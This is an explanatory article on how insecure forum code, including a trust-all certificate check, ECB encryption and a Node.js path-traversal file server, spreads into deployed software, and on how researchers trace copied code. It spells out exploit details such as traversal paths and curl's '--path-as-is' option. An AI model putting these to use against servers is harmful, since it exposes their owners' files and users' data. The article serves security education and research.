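# How flawed technical advice spreads through developer forums into deployed systems

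## How a forum answer ends up in running software

Developer forums are websites where programmers ask each other technical questions and post code in reply. One of the largest, Stack Overflow, opened in 2008, and its answers stay online for anyone to search, read and copy. Much of the code is in snippets, a few lines that a reader can paste into a program. Some snippets are insecure, meaning that an attacker could exploit them if someone uses them as posted. When a programmer pastes one into a phone app or a server program and releases it, the flaw reaches everyone who runs that software, most of whom have never visited the forum. Researchers have studied this route since the early 2010s, mainly from Stack Overflow into Android apps and open-source projects. Their findings are now also relevant to shared stores of AI-written answers, which people and AI agents both read and add to. AI agents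 are AI models that carry out tasks in steps, running commands and editing files themselves.

### The workings of a question-and-answer site

A question on Stack Overflow has a title, a body and a few tags that name its topic, and other users post answers below it. Readers vote posts up or down. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2026) defines a post's score as its upvotes minus its downvotes. The person who asked can also mark one answer as accepted. According to a user guide on Meta Stack Exchange, the discussion site for Stack Overflow's network, that mark shows which answer solved the asker's problem or dealt with the question most thoroughly. Most sites in the network pin the accepted answer to the top of the page, though Stack Overflow does not. Microsoft tells users of its own question-and-answer site that an accepted answer is not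 always the best one.

Good questions and useful answers earn reputation points, a rough measure of how much the community trusts someone. A user with 2,000 points can change other people's posts immediately, while anyone with fewer can only suggest an edit, which normally takes effect after two reviewers approve it. Reviewers rejected about 16% of the 3.9 million suggested edits that Shanto and colleagues analysed. The researchers read 690 of the rejected edits and found that roughly a quarter would have introduced something incorrect or harmful. Review therefore stops some bad changes to existing posts, but reviewers don't need any knowledge of security.

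Readers can also post a warning comment, which tells other readers that the code above it is insecure. This is the most direct signal the site offers, but a weak one. *RAG-Reflect* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and Ngom, 2026) notes that comments don't affect anyone's reputation and that the page hides some of them by default. It cites earlier research in which only about 5% of comments led to an edit. An edit can also come years after the comment. In one of the paper's examples, a commenter pointed out in December 2018 that a Python answer from 2011 relied on an obsolete module, but the code didn't change until September 2022.

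Stack Overflow keeps every version of a post but displays only the latest. *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution on Open-Source Software*, by Jallow, Schilling and colleagues, describes a Java answer from August 2009 whose code for handling XML, a common data format, could let an attacker extract confidential data. The last edit to the flawed code was in February 2011. Almost ten years later a commenter described the vulnerability, and in March 2021 a corrected version replaced the code. Visitors now see the corrected version, but in January 2012 someone added the older one to Apache Lucene-Solr, a popular open-source search project, presumably because the post displayed it at the time. A copy gets the correction only if somebody goes back to check the post, which is easier if the programmer left an attribution, a note in the source code that links to it.

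### A certificate error and its quick fix

Suppose a developer is writing an Android app that logs users in to a company's server over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic (many programmers still use its older name, SSL). The first connection attempt fails, and the log shows an exception with the message "Trust anchor for certification path not found".

That message comes from the certificate check. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a conversation, but it does not establish who is at the other end. The server therefore presents a certificate, a small file that ties its name to its public key. A certificate authority, an organisation that verifies who owns which name, normally signs the file. Android comes with a list of trusted authorities. *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues, 2020) reports that there were 138 of them in June 2020. The phone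 checks that the signature leads back to one of these authorities, that the certificate names the server the app is connecting to, and that the certificate is still valid.

The server in this story is legitimate, and Android Developers' *Security with network protocols*, Google's guide for app programmers, gives the usual reasons such a server fails the certificate check. Its certificate may come from a company's private authority that Android does not recognize, or the server may have signed its own certificate, as test servers often do. Sometimes the server has omitted one link in the chain of signatures. The right fix for a private or self-signed certificate is to name the issuer in the app's configuration file, which adds only that issuer to those the app trusts. For a missing link, the operator fixes the server.

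But the developer searches for the error text and finds a snippet. It replaces Android's TrustManager, the component that performs the check, with a custom one whose central method looks like this:

```java
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String authType) { }
```

The method that checks certificates is empty. It is meant to raise an error when a certificate is bad and return normally when it is good. An empty method never raises an error, so the app accepts every certificate, including one an attacker has just made. The exception disappears, the login works, and the app still encrypts its traffic.

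Then a customer opens the app in a café. An attacker on the same Wi-Fi network tampers with the lookup that turns the server's name into a network address, so the app connects to the attacker's machine, which presents a certificate the attacker made. The app accepts it and sends the password to the attacker over an encrypted connection. If the attacker's machine passes everything along to the real server, the customer notices nothing. This is a man-in-the-middle attack, and Google's *How to fix apps containing an unsafe implementation of TrustManager* warns that the attacker can change the data as well as read it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, notes in *Android Network Communication* that app traffic usually crosses untrusted networks such as public Wi-Fi. *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, by Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, states that SSL's protection against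 an active attacker on the network depends on checking certificates correctly.

Fahl, Harbach and colleagues found developers who had gone through much of this sequence (*Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World*, 2013). The researchers searched Stack Overflow for phrases such as "trust all certificates" and read threads in which people asked how to work with self-signed certificates or get rid of the exception. The answers mostly explained how to switch off the certificate check, without mentioning the danger. Those threads had more than 30,000 views. A search for certificate pinning, a technique that makes the check stricter, returned three results with fewer than 600 views in total.

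### Where someone could have stopped it

In the café case, the person who wrote the forum answer had the first chance to prevent the flaw, by giving the proper fix or at least a warning. Readers could then have warned others in the comments, which they sometimes do, to little effect. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) matched forum code against Android apps. The insecure snippet they found most often was a TrustManager that accepts every certificate. Comments on the snippet warned about it, but it still matched code in 180,388 apps, although a match alone doesn't prove that the developer got the code from the forum.

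After that, it was up to the developer to understand the snippet, reject it, or remove it before release. Fahl and colleagues contacted 78 developers of vulnerable apps and interviewed the 14 who agreed. Five of the 14 had switched off the check to work with test servers and then forgotten to switch it back on. Others had shipped such code on purpose, without knowing what it did. One recalled that the forum "only said that it makes self-signed certificates work". Interviews with 14 volunteers cannot show how common each mistake is, but they do show that both happen.

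Static analysis, which checks code without running it, can catch faults the developer misses. Android Developers point to automatic checks for TrustManagers whose methods do nothing. Empty methods are among the easiest faults for static analysis to detect, but the developer still has to act on the result.

App store review is the last check before an app reaches the public. Google Play's policy since May 2016 has been to block apps with unsafe TrustManagers. When Oltrogge and colleagues submitted vulnerable apps as a test, Google Play caught only trivial versions of the flaw. Their static analysis of 15,000 recent apps found vulnerable certificate code in 5,511. Apple's stricter review had done no better some years earlier. Fahl and colleagues intercepted the encrypted traffic of 697 iPhone apps and obtained sensitive information from 98.

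An update can still fix a flaw that gets through the app store's checks, if the developer understands the problem. One company needed two attempts to fix its vulnerable banking app, even though the researchers had sent it the necessary code. Another developer responded to the warning by adding a check of the server's name, but the app still accepted any self-signed certificate. The added check doesn't help, because an attacker who signs the certificate can write any name in it. In its notice to affected developers, Google suggests asking technical questions about the vulnerability on Stack Overflow.

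### Encryption that leaves patterns visible

A second example, the use of a weak encryption mode, involves no error message and no disabled protection. AES, the standard method for encrypting data with a secret key, works on blocks of 16 bytes, so longer data needs a rule for handling successive blocks, called the mode. The simplest mode, ECB (electronic codebook), encrypts each block separately with the same key, so identical blocks of data produce identical encrypted blocks. If a clinic encrypts its records this way and the diagnosis fills exactly one block in each, a thief who copies the file cannot read the diagnoses but can see which patients share one. Learning one patient's diagnosis then reveals it for the whole group. A simple picture encrypted in ECB mode can remain recognisable because areas of one colour become areas of one repeated pattern.

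In Java, a programmer who requests only "AES" gets ECB mode. Fischer and colleagues found encryption snippets of under five lines that did this, and suggested that developers might not know about the default or its weakness. A safer mode such as GCM must be named explicitly and needs a value that never repeats under the same key, so the secure snippet is a little longer and looks more complicated. Leaving out the mode is also harder to notice than the mistake in code that accepts every certificate, which looks suspiciously empty.

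### Three kinds of flawed advice

Both of these snippets were insecure when they were written, and a knowledgeable reader could have objected that day. Other advice is reasonable at first, but later discoveries make it insecure. For example, SHA-1 is a method for computing a short fingerprint of a file, and certificate authorities once signed the SHA-1 fingerprint of each certificate they issued. After researchers learned to make two different files with the same fingerprint, such a signature no longer proved which file the authority had approved. The major authorities stopped issuing these certificates by 2016, and Android 10 rejects them in TLS connections, according to Android Developers. Recommending one in a tutorial was once ordinary advice. Researchers' classifications can become outdated too. In 2017, Fischer and colleagues still classified snippets that used SHA-1 as "secure", considering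 them poor practice but not easy to attack.

Some code is safe only in its original setting. CBC, another mode for AES, is vulnerable when a server decrypts messages from strangers and responds differently to malformed ones. An attacker can repeatedly send altered messages and work out the hidden text from the responses. A program that encrypts files on its own disk gives an outsider no responses to study. Fischer and colleagues therefore rated CBC insecure between a client and a server and secure elsewhere, though the snippet may be identical in both cases.

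The accept-every-certificate snippet probably doesn't belong here, even though it does little harm on a developer's desk with a test server and invented passwords. Android Developers tells programmers not to use it "even temporarily", and the five forgetful developers are a good reason to agree. Since Android 7, programmers have had a better way to get the same convenience, a debug setting for test certificates that, according to Oltrogge and colleagues, cannot remain active in an app published on Google Play.

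These cases need different remedies. A check at the time of posting can catch code that is already insecure, but not code whose weakness nobody has discovered yet. That code has to be corrected later, and the correction has to reach the copies too. When code's safety depends on its setting, the conditions have to accompany the snippet, but they are usually in the paragraph above it, which the programmer does not paste.

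### Why working code can be insecure

Developers naturally test a login screen by logging in. With a legitimate server, the certificate check makes no difference to that test unless the server's certificate is self-signed. In that case, the app fails the test with the check and passes without it, so ordinary testing pushes the developer towards the flaw. ECB encryption also passes its obvious test, since a message that is encrypted and then decrypted comes back intact. Security depends on how a program handles hostile input, which even extensive normal use may never supply.

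Developers can test an app and still miss a flaw if they use the wrong test. Two of the developers whom Fahl and colleagues interviewed saw no problem even after the researchers had explained it. In one account, a developer connected a phone to a laptop's Wi-Fi hotspot and inspected the traffic with Wireshark, a program that displays network data. The data was indeed properly encrypted, so the developer did not understand the concern. But watching traffic cannot reveal this flaw, because an attacker exploits it by intercepting the connection and presenting a different certificate. To find it, a tester has to do the same and check whether the app rejects the connection.

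The forum's own signals have the same blind spot. Someone whose error has just disappeared has good reason to accept the answer and vote for it, and in experiments developers have tended to prefer working code to secure code. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites earlier findings that acceptance, score and reputation have misled users into taking insecure advice.

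No single research method gives a full account of how flaws get from a forum post to an attack. A case history can follow one flaw the whole way but can't show how typical it is. Clone detection, which finds identical or nearly identical code in different places, can count the programs that contain a forum snippet, but it usually can't prove whether the code was copied from the forum or to it. Votes and edit histories show how readers responded to a flawed answer and how long it went uncorrected. Experiments can show that a source of advice, or a warning, changed what developers wrote, at least on a small task under observation. Tests of AI models show whether their answers contain the same flaws, but not whether anyone uses those answers in released software.

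## The history of one flawed file server, 2010 to 2025

Jafar Akhoundali, a doctoral candidate at Leiden University, came across a short web server that someone had posted on the code-hosting site GitHub in 2010. It let outsiders read files they should not have been able to reach. In *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025), Akhoundali, Rietveld, Hamidi and colleagues traced the same flaw through forums, documentation and programming courses. They then searched GitHub for projects that contained it, attacked copies of those projects on their own machine, and asked chatbots to write the same kind of server.

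### How a web address can lead outside the public folder

A static file server sends files from one folder to anyone who requests them over the web. If the public folder is `/home/myapp` and a visitor asks for `/index.html`, the server sends `/home/myapp/index.html`. In Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, the central lines can be as short as this:

```javascript
const uri = url.parse(request.url).pathname;
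const filename = path.join(process.cwd(), uri);
const fileContent = fs.readFileSync(filename);
response.write(fileContent);
```

The first line extracts the path from the requested address. The second joins that path to the folder where the server is running, and the last two read the file and send it.

In a file path, two dots mean "the folder above". The `join` function puts its two pieces end to end and then resolves the dots. If an attacker requests `/../../etc/passwd`, joining it to the public folder produces `/home/myapp/../../etc/passwd`. The first pair of dots cancels `myapp` and the second cancels `home`, leaving `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts on a Unix-like system. The code never checks whether the result is still inside the public folder. An attacker who doesn't know how deep that folder is can add more `../` segments, because going up from the top folder has no effect.

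This is path traversal, number 22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of software weakness. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page links 13,402 recorded vulnerabilities to it. The attacker can read any file that the file server has permission to read. On Linux that includes `/proc/self/environ`, which exposes the server's environment variables, where programmers often keep passwords and access keys. The attacker can also request `/dev/urandom`, an endless supply of random data. The server tries to load all of it into memory before sending it, so it runs out of memory and crashes.

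### Fifteen years of copies and comments

The oldest version that Akhoundali and colleagues found is a Gist, GitHub's format for sharing single snippets. The user ryanflorence posted it in 2010 under the title *Node.JS static file web server*, as a handy script for starting a server in any directory. It collected 543 stars, which users give to things they like, and 204 forks, or personal copies. Both numbers are unusually high for a Gist.

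A commenter pointed out in 2012 that the code was vulnerable. In 2014 a second developer raised the same concern, and another tested the code and replied that it was safe. A third warning, in June 2018, included an address that would let someone "read any file they want". In March 2020 another user replied that the person who wrote the warning must not know how `path.join` works, because the code could not read files outside its folder. That was wrong, because joining `/opt/app/www` to `/../../../../etc/passwd` gives `/etc/passwd`. Akhoundali posted a single line of Node.js showing this under the Gist in 2025, along with a working attack.

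Commenters did notice and fix an ordinary bug. Node.js had moved one of the functions that the script used, which caused an error, and at least eight people discussed the replacement. One asked for a correction "for future generations". In June 2016 someone posted a complete repaired version that ran properly but still contained the unsafe `join`. Everyone who ran the old script on a newer Node.js saw the error, but the path traversal flaw never interrupted anyone's work.

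The flaw had meanwhile appeared in more authoritative places, including MDN, Mozilla's developer site, which volunteers help to write. MDN had a vulnerable file server from 2015 and corrected it only in 2022. The current version, in *Node.js server without a framework*, joins the paths and then checks that the result begins with the name of the public folder. This stops the attack described above but leaves a small gap, because a neighbouring folder called `static-old` also begins with `static` and would pass the check. An unofficial copy of the MDN page still displays older code with no check, so readers who find it through a search engine get the flaw that Mozilla removed.

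A vulnerable version appeared in a Stack Overflow answer in late 2015. None of the answer's several updates fixed the flaw, and it was still vulnerable when Akhoundali and colleagues wrote their paper. The page had more than 758,000 views, making it the 115th most viewed question about Node.js. In a second thread, with over 88,000 views, a developer suspected the problem in 2016 but could not confirm it, and readers kept assuming the code was safe. Several Node.js courses taught the pattern too. One project with the flaw belonged to a web development course at a leading US university, and its maintainer corrected newer course material after hearing from the researchers.

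Page views are a poor measure of how many people copied the flawed answer, since most visitors may have copied nothing. They do show that the answer was easy to find and that it went uncorrected despite a very large audience.

### A test that always passed

The developer who tested the code in 2014 was right to test it, but Akhoundali and colleagues think the test was misleading. Web browsers and curl, a command-line program for making web requests, simplify an address before sending it. If a tester types `http://localhost:8888/../../etc/passwd`, the browser removes the `../` parts and requests `/etc/passwd`. The server adds its own folder at the front, looks for `/home/myapp/etc/passwd`, finds nothing and returns a "not found" error. To the tester, the server appears to have blocked the attack.

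Curl sends the address unchanged if the user adds the option `--path-as-is`. Attackers can use that option or write their own program, so the tidying protects nobody. The 2018 warning was therefore correct and specific, but a reader who pasted its example into a browser would have seen it fail. The warning needed to include the command that makes the attack work.

At least one programmer read the evidence correctly. In an undated forum question, *Is this method of static file serving safe in node.js?*, the programmer described trying the dots on a home-made server, noticed that the browser seemed to be removing them, and suspected that an attacker could get around this. The replies confirmed the suspicion and suggested two fixes. The misleading test may not explain every dismissal, since the reply of March 2020 mentioned no test and relied on a mistaken idea of what `path.join` does.

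These testers, like the developer in the previous section who inspected encrypted traffic with Wireshark, had a real result that did not answer the question. On a forum, such a result does further damage because it stays posted below the warning, where later readers can mistake it for a refutation.

### From 40,546 projects to 1,756 working attacks

To find out how far the flaw had spread, Akhoundali and colleagues built a program that searched GitHub and tested what it found. It started with words that a Node.js file server is likely to contain, such as `http.createServer` and `path`. GitHub's code search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so the program repeatedly split its search into narrower ones by adding words from files it had already downloaded. It collected 41,870 files from 40,546 projects.

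Most of those files only shared some vocabulary with the vulnerable server. The researchers used Semgrep, a static analysis tool, to check whether text from a visitor's request could reach the command that opens a file. It flagged 8,397 files. The program then tried to start each one inside a container, which isolates it from the rest of the machine. This failed for 3,908 files, for instance because the code was too old or needed special setup. The other 4,489 started and opened a network connection.

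In the last step, a real attack, the researchers put a file of random characters in the container's root directory, outside the public folder, and sent requests that tried to fetch it. If the random characters came back, the server was vulnerable. The attack worked in 1,756 cases. Plain dots and slashes were enough in 1,749 of them, five needed the dots and slashes encoded, and two needed a subfolder name in front.

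Because the program had stolen a file each time, these 1,756 results contain practically no false alarms. Static analysis alone would have given a much higher count, since the attacks succeeded against only 39% of the flagged programs that ran. But the search missed many vulnerable servers. When the researchers manually ran the 30 most popular projects that had failed to start, nine were vulnerable. They also left out forks, and the most popular project in their data had more than 5,200.

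Their severity figures are less convincing. They report a median of 9.1 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for rating vulnerabilities. With the settings they describe, a server scores 9.1 only if an attacker can both read its files and crash it, and they managed to crash only 484 of the 1,756. A server that only leaks files over the network would score 7.5, which is still high.

A successful attack in a container also doesn't show that anyone runs the program where strangers can reach it. Some maintainers later replied that they used the server only for development or testing. Akhoundali and colleagues answer that an attacker on the same network could still exploit it, which is true, but the danger is smaller than for a public website. They report no attacks by anyone else.

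### Few maintainers fixed the flaw

The researchers had GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, write a patch for each vulnerable project. The patch, usually five lines long, rejects any request whose path contains two dots in a row. The program then restarted the server, checked that an ordinary request still worked, and repeated the attacks. In total, 1,600 patches passed.

Only 63 projects had fixed the public version of their code. Leiden University's *Vulnerability in open-source code has been floating around for 15 years* (2025) incorrectly reports that around 1,600 projects "have already been patched". The researchers made and tested those patches on their own copies.

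Telling maintainers about the flaw was harder than writing the patches, because attackers can also read a public report. The researchers contacted 31 very popular projects privately, and 13 fixed the flaw. For less popular projects, they usually began with a public message that gave no details and asked for a private way to talk. They posted 245 of these messages, and 70 projects reacted. If the flaw was still there after 30 days, they sent a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can accept without writing any code. Maintainers accepted 46 of 433 pull requests and wrote their own fix in four other cases, so 50 of these projects repaired the flaw. Altogether, 63 of the 464 full reports led to a fix.

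The projects contacted privately were also far more popular, and popular projects probably have more people available to deal with security reports, so the results don't show that private contact works four times as well. They do show that a finished five-line patch is often not enough. At the time of the paper, maintainers had neither accepted nor closed 363 of the pull requests. Among the few who gave a reason for closing one, two took the report for spam and one said that the project was no longer maintained.

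Most owners of vulnerable code received no report, because the researchers mainly left out unpopular and abandoned projects. The 63 repairs come to less than 4% of the servers they had broken into.

Popular projects can also stay vulnerable. In August 2023 Akhoundali, posting as JafarAkhondali, described the same type of flaw in webui-aria2, a browser interface for a download program. The security company Snyk lists no fixed version in *Path Traversal Affecting webui-aria2 package, versions* (2024).

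### Did the projects copy it?

The dates make copying plausible. The Gist came first, the documentation and forum answers followed, and the number of vulnerable files added to GitHub rose each year until about 2017. It started rising again in 2019, when a popular free Node.js course came out. Akhoundali and colleagues suggest the course as a possible cause but say this needs more evidence. The number of programmers was growing over the same years, which would have produced more vulnerable servers anyway.

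A simpler explanation for some of them is that people make this mistake by themselves. The programmer who asked the forum question about browsers had written a vulnerable server from scratch, attaching the requested address to the folder name with a plus sign. The older Mozilla code puts a dot in front of the address and never uses `join` to build the path. Both have the same weakness as the Gist, but neither looks like a copy of it. Since the researchers selected projects by keywords and by how the programs behaved, their 1,756 cases could include any number of independent mistakes. Linking a project to a particular post takes other evidence, such as an attribution or a match from clone detection.

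Akhoundali and colleagues chose this snippet because they had already seen it in several projects, two of them prominent, so it isn't typical. A flawed forum answer picked at random might well never have been copied into a project. Still, the case shows that a known flaw can survive public warnings for well over a decade, and how this happens.

### Chatbots wrote the same flaw

Akhoundali and colleagues also asked eight chatbots or chatbot modes to write a static file server in Node.js without third-party libraries. The eight included GPT-3.5 and the creative, balanced and precise modes of Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers repeated each request ten times and attacked every program the chatbots wrote.

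| What the researchers asked for | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|
| A file server, with no mention of security | 76 of 80 |
| The same server, after a second request to make it secure | 42 of 80 |
| A secure file server from the start | 56 of 80 |

GPT-3.5 and Copilot's balanced mode never produced a secure server, however the researchers phrased the request. Copilot's precise mode did best when asked to secure code it had already written. Overall, asking for security in a follow-up request worked better than asking at the beginning, which is a little surprising. Perhaps models detect faults more easily in existing code, but ten attempts per chatbot are too few to support a firm conclusion about the difference.

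The researchers conclude that the models probably learned the flawed pattern from their training data. That is likely, given how often the pattern appears in public code, but the models may instead have independently made the same easy mistake as the forum programmer, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers did not examine the training data or try to trace an answer to the Gist. They also banned third-party libraries, which made the task harder than usual, because developers often use an established library that already handles these paths safely.

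These models are old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a model released in 2026 would write. Nobody appears to have published the same test on current models. The closest is a small part of a study by Rashidi (2026), *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, in which open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, wrote Python code to serve a file by name from a directory. Of 12 programs, five contained a pattern that Rashidi associates with path traversal, and eight contained a safe way of joining paths. At least one program must have contained both, so the risky pattern doesn't prove that a program was vulnerable. Rashidi also searched the text of the programs without trying to attack them.

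Stronger models still make security mistakes on larger tasks. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six leading AI agents programming tasks without mentioning security. The best agent wrote code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of the tasks.

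## How researchers establish where copied code came from

When the same insecure lines appear in a forum answer and an app, the app's developer may have copied them from the answer, the person who answered may have copied them from a project, both may have used the same official example, or two people may have written them separately. Researchers can't tell whether a better forum answer would have kept the flaw out of the app unless they know the code's provenance, meaning where it came from and which copies it passed through. To establish this, they look for a link in the code, compare the code, and check which copy is older.

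### Links that programmers leave in their code

Stack Overflow's licence requires anyone who republishes its content to credit it, and programmers who do so usually link to the post in a comment beside the code. Baltes and Diehl (2018), in *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, measured how often Java programmers include this attribution. Because searching for links would find only the attributed copies, they first had to find copies by other means.

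| How Baltes and Diehl looked for copies | Copies found | Copies with a link |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written search patterns for code from the ten most cited Java answers | 4,198 files | 402 (9.6%) |
| A clone detector, with 222 snippets and 2,313 popular projects | 297 files | 70 (24%) |
| Exact matches of longer snippets from well-rated answers, in 64,281 projects | 1,369 matches | 104 (7.6%) |

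The researchers conclude that at most a quarter of copied snippets carry the required link. In a survey of 122 developers, a somewhat higher share, 40%, said they had added a link in a comment the last time they copied or adapted a snippet, and 49% said they had left no reference.

A link is the best evidence available, but it can be vague. About three quarters of the links in the first search led to a question, which may have many answers below it. Some links may point only to an explanation the programmer found useful. Links also disappear from most phone apps, because compiling removes the comments that contain them. Programmers who leave links may be unusually careful in other ways, so Jallow and colleagues regard a study limited to attributed code as incomplete and biased.

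### Matching the code itself

Clone detection doesn't depend on the programmer leaving a note. Suppose a forum answer contains this five-line method, which encrypts data in the weak ECB mode because it doesn't name a better one:

```java
byte[] encrypt(byte[] data, SecretKey key) throws Exception {
    Cipher c = Cipher.getInstance("AES");
    c.init(Cipher.ENCRYPT_MODE, key);
    return c.doFinal(data);
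}
```

A programmer pastes it into a clinic's app and chooses more descriptive names:

```java
byte[] protect(byte[] record, SecretKey secret) throws Exception {
    Cipher aes = Cipher.getInstance("AES");
    aes.init(Cipher.ENCRYPT_MODE, secret);
    return aes.doFinal(record);
}
```

The two methods do the same thing, but a tool that compares them line by line as plain text finds only one match, the closing brace.

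A token-based tool first splits the code into its smallest meaningful parts, such as names, brackets and quoted strings, and can then replace each name the programmer chose with a placeholder. The second line of both methods becomes `Cipher NAME = Cipher.getInstance("AES");`, and the other lines match as well. Some tools can also match code with larger edits. In *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (2018), Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues set one such tool, SourcererCC, to accept methods that were at least 80% similar, so a long copy could gain or lose a few lines and still match.

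Deciding how much a tool should ignore is hard. If it replaces every name and string, the same line becomes `NAME NAME = NAME.NAME(STRING);`, which also matches `Logger log = Logger.getLogger("app");`. Worse, it matches the secure version of the line, which differs only in its string, `"AES/GCM/NoPadding"`. Baltes and Diehl left names and strings alone to avoid false matches, so their detector would have missed the clinic's copy.

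Researchers can also compare dependency graphs, which record how the statements in a program rely on each other. In the example, the second line creates an object, the third prepares it with the key, and the fourth uses it on the data. A programmer can rename everything and insert a log message in the middle without changing those connections. Fischer and colleagues used such graphs to look for forum code in apps from Google Play, where the original source code usually isn't available. But Java's encryption library requires everyone to create the object, prepare it and use it in that order, so two programmers who have never seen the forum answer can produce the same graph.

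### Short matches and missed copies

Most short matches are weak evidence of copying. Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues compared 72,365 Java snippets from accepted answers with 111 open-source projects. They first counted matches of six lines or more and checked 382 of them by hand. Of those, 322 were trivial, such as routine methods for reading a value or comparing two objects, and 34 were worth studying. When they raised the minimum to ten lines, 102 of 382 were worth studying.

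Longer snippets don't always help, though. One snippet in Baltes and Diehl's second search was a long list of characters not allowed in file names. It produced 272 matches, nearly half the total, but most of the matching files used the list for some other purpose. The researchers excluded these matches.

Several studies count only copies of at least ten lines. This minimum is sensible in general, but it can exclude the snippets that matter most for security, such as the one-line empty method that accepts every certificate and the five-line encryption example above.

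Strict settings also miss many real copies. Baltes and Diehl tested their detector on files that linked to the source of their copied code. On the strict setting, all 51 matches were real copies, but the detector found only 35% of the linked copies. A looser setting found 53% but began to match pieces of ordinary loops, so they kept the strict one.

Many forum snippets are incomplete programs, which some clone detectors can't read. When Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues tried NiCad, a widely used clone detector, it could not read 44,960 of their 72,365 snippets. The two tools they used instead found 2,289 different matches in total but agreed on only 110, partly because one compares only whole methods. A count of copied snippets therefore depends heavily on the tool and its settings.

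### Comparing dates

To find out which copy of matching code came first, researchers can compare the dated records of changes that GitHub projects and Stack Overflow both keep. If the code was in the project before anyone posted it on the forum, the project didn't copy it from there. Jallow and colleagues applied this rule to about 102,000 sections of project code that matched forum snippets. For roughly one in six, every matching snippet was too recent to be the source.

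Stack Overflow's public data makes this comparison difficult because it records versions of whole posts, so a new version may contain changed code or just a spelling correction in the text. *SOTorrent* (Baltes, Treude and Diehl, 2018) describes a dataset that separates code changes from text changes. It splits each version of a post into blocks of text and code, then uses a similarity measure to link each block to its earlier version. The August 2018 release contained 77.6 million code block versions and listed 6,035,737 links to Stack Overflow posts from 436,615 public GitHub repositories. A researcher can start from one answer and retrieve every version of its code, the date of each edit, and the GitHub files that cite it.

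The last official release of SOTorrent was in December 2020, and no updates are coming in the foreseeable future, according to its website, *The SOTorrent Dataset*. The maintainer had been personally paying to host copies on BigQuery, Google's service for searching large datasets, but has removed them. Other researchers can build a newer version because the software is public. Jallow and Bugiel did this for *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (2025), using data from June 2022, so their version ends before ChatGPT's release.

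The dataset also doesn't record which programming language a snippet is in, so researchers have to guess from the post's tags or with a program. When Jallow and Bugiel tried to repeat an earlier study of C and C++ code, the current version of one such program classified 4,901 of the study's 11,235 flawed answers as Java.

Even with reliable dates, a piece of project code often has several possible sources on the forum. In the study by Jallow and colleagues, the average matching section of Python code matched almost five snippets, and one matched 68. To choose among them, the researchers discarded snippets that were too recent, favored closer matches, favored answers over questions, and then generally took the post with the highest score. They tested these rules on 315 sections from files that contained a link, after hiding the link from the program. The rules picked the linked post in 304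 cases, but those files cited only 37 different answers, and programmers who leave no link may choose their sources differently.

### Code that moves from projects to forums

People who answer forum questions also copy code, and people who ask them often post their own. In their 2017 paper *Stack Overflow*, An, Mlouki and colleagues looked for matches between forum posts and 399 Android apps, and used dates to infer which way the code had moved. They found 232 snippets in 62 apps that appeared after a matching post, and 1,226 posts containing code that had already appeared in an app. Another 126 snippets seemed to have gone from one app to the forum and then into a second app, taking a median of 490 days.

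These numbers don't show that apps supply the forum more often than the forum supplies apps, because the first counts snippets and the second counts posts. The researchers also picked the apps because their files already showed signs of copying, namely similar code under different licences. The 112 longest posts were all questions, so the programmers were probably showing code that didn't work. Of these posts, 94 concerned one component, the menu that slides in from the side of an Android screen. Google's development tools have supplied a ready-made version of that menu, so a question and an app could easily contain the same code without either being the source of the other.

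One case studied by An and colleagues shows how dates can mislead. A programmer posted a question and solved the problem alone the same day. The code appeared in an app called Clover a day after the post. The dates suggest that the app copied the code from the forum, but the researchers think the programmer may have been a developer of the app who posted unfinished code and saved it to the project afterwards. They say they cannot prove copying in any particular case. They wrote to 23 developers, and all six who replied said they had copied code from Stack Overflow at some point. But when they asked one developer about a specific snippet, the developer said it had come from another project.

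Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues required written evidence of copying, such as a remark in the post that its author had "borrowed" the code. By that standard, 153 snippets had been copied from the open-source projects to Stack Overflow and one had been copied the other way. The imbalance is largely due to the study's design. The researchers wanted to study copying to the forum, so they chose project versions from 2013 or earlier, which had less opportunity to copy from it. Still, the 153 cases show that faults in a forum answer can come from a respected project, and most of those answers were outdated by the time of the study.

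### When both copies have the same source

In another 109 cases, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues found that the forum code came from somewhere outside the 111 projects. Of these, 63 came from Java's own source code, 18 from websites and three from books. In 49 of the 109, the project also credited the outside source. Someone who had only the matching code and the dates could have concluded that the forum had copied the project, or the reverse. For a further 65 matches, the researchers found no evidence of which way the code had been copied.

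They could recognise a shared source only where somebody had acknowledged it. Baltes and Diehl looked for the same thing by following the links in 169 answers, and 21 of those answers led to another page with the same code. That is a minimum, because an author who copies without saying so leaves no link to follow. Most copied code carries no credit, so Jallow and colleagues offer little reassurance when they point out that the 43 projects in which they found outdated, flawed forum code credited no outside source other than Stack Overflow.

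For example, a project that contains the file server from the previous section could have got it from the Gist, MDN, Stack Overflow or a course.

### Whole files copied between projects

Open-source programmers also copy entire files between projects, and these are much easier to trace because identical files have the same hash, or short fingerprint. *Tracing Vulnerable Code Lineage* (Reid, Eng and colleagues, 2021) starts with a file that has a known vulnerability and collects its earlier versions. It then searches World of Code, a nearly complete collection of open-source software, for every project that contains any of those versions.

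If the original project fixes the flaw, the copies still contain it. Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2022), in *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software*, call these unfixed flaws orphan vulnerabilities. They used hashes to search for the affected files across World of Code, which then covered 3.1 billion commits, or saved sets of changes. Automatic tools can warn a project about a new vulnerability in a library it declares as a dependency, but a copied file comes with no such declaration, so its new owner may never hear about the fix.

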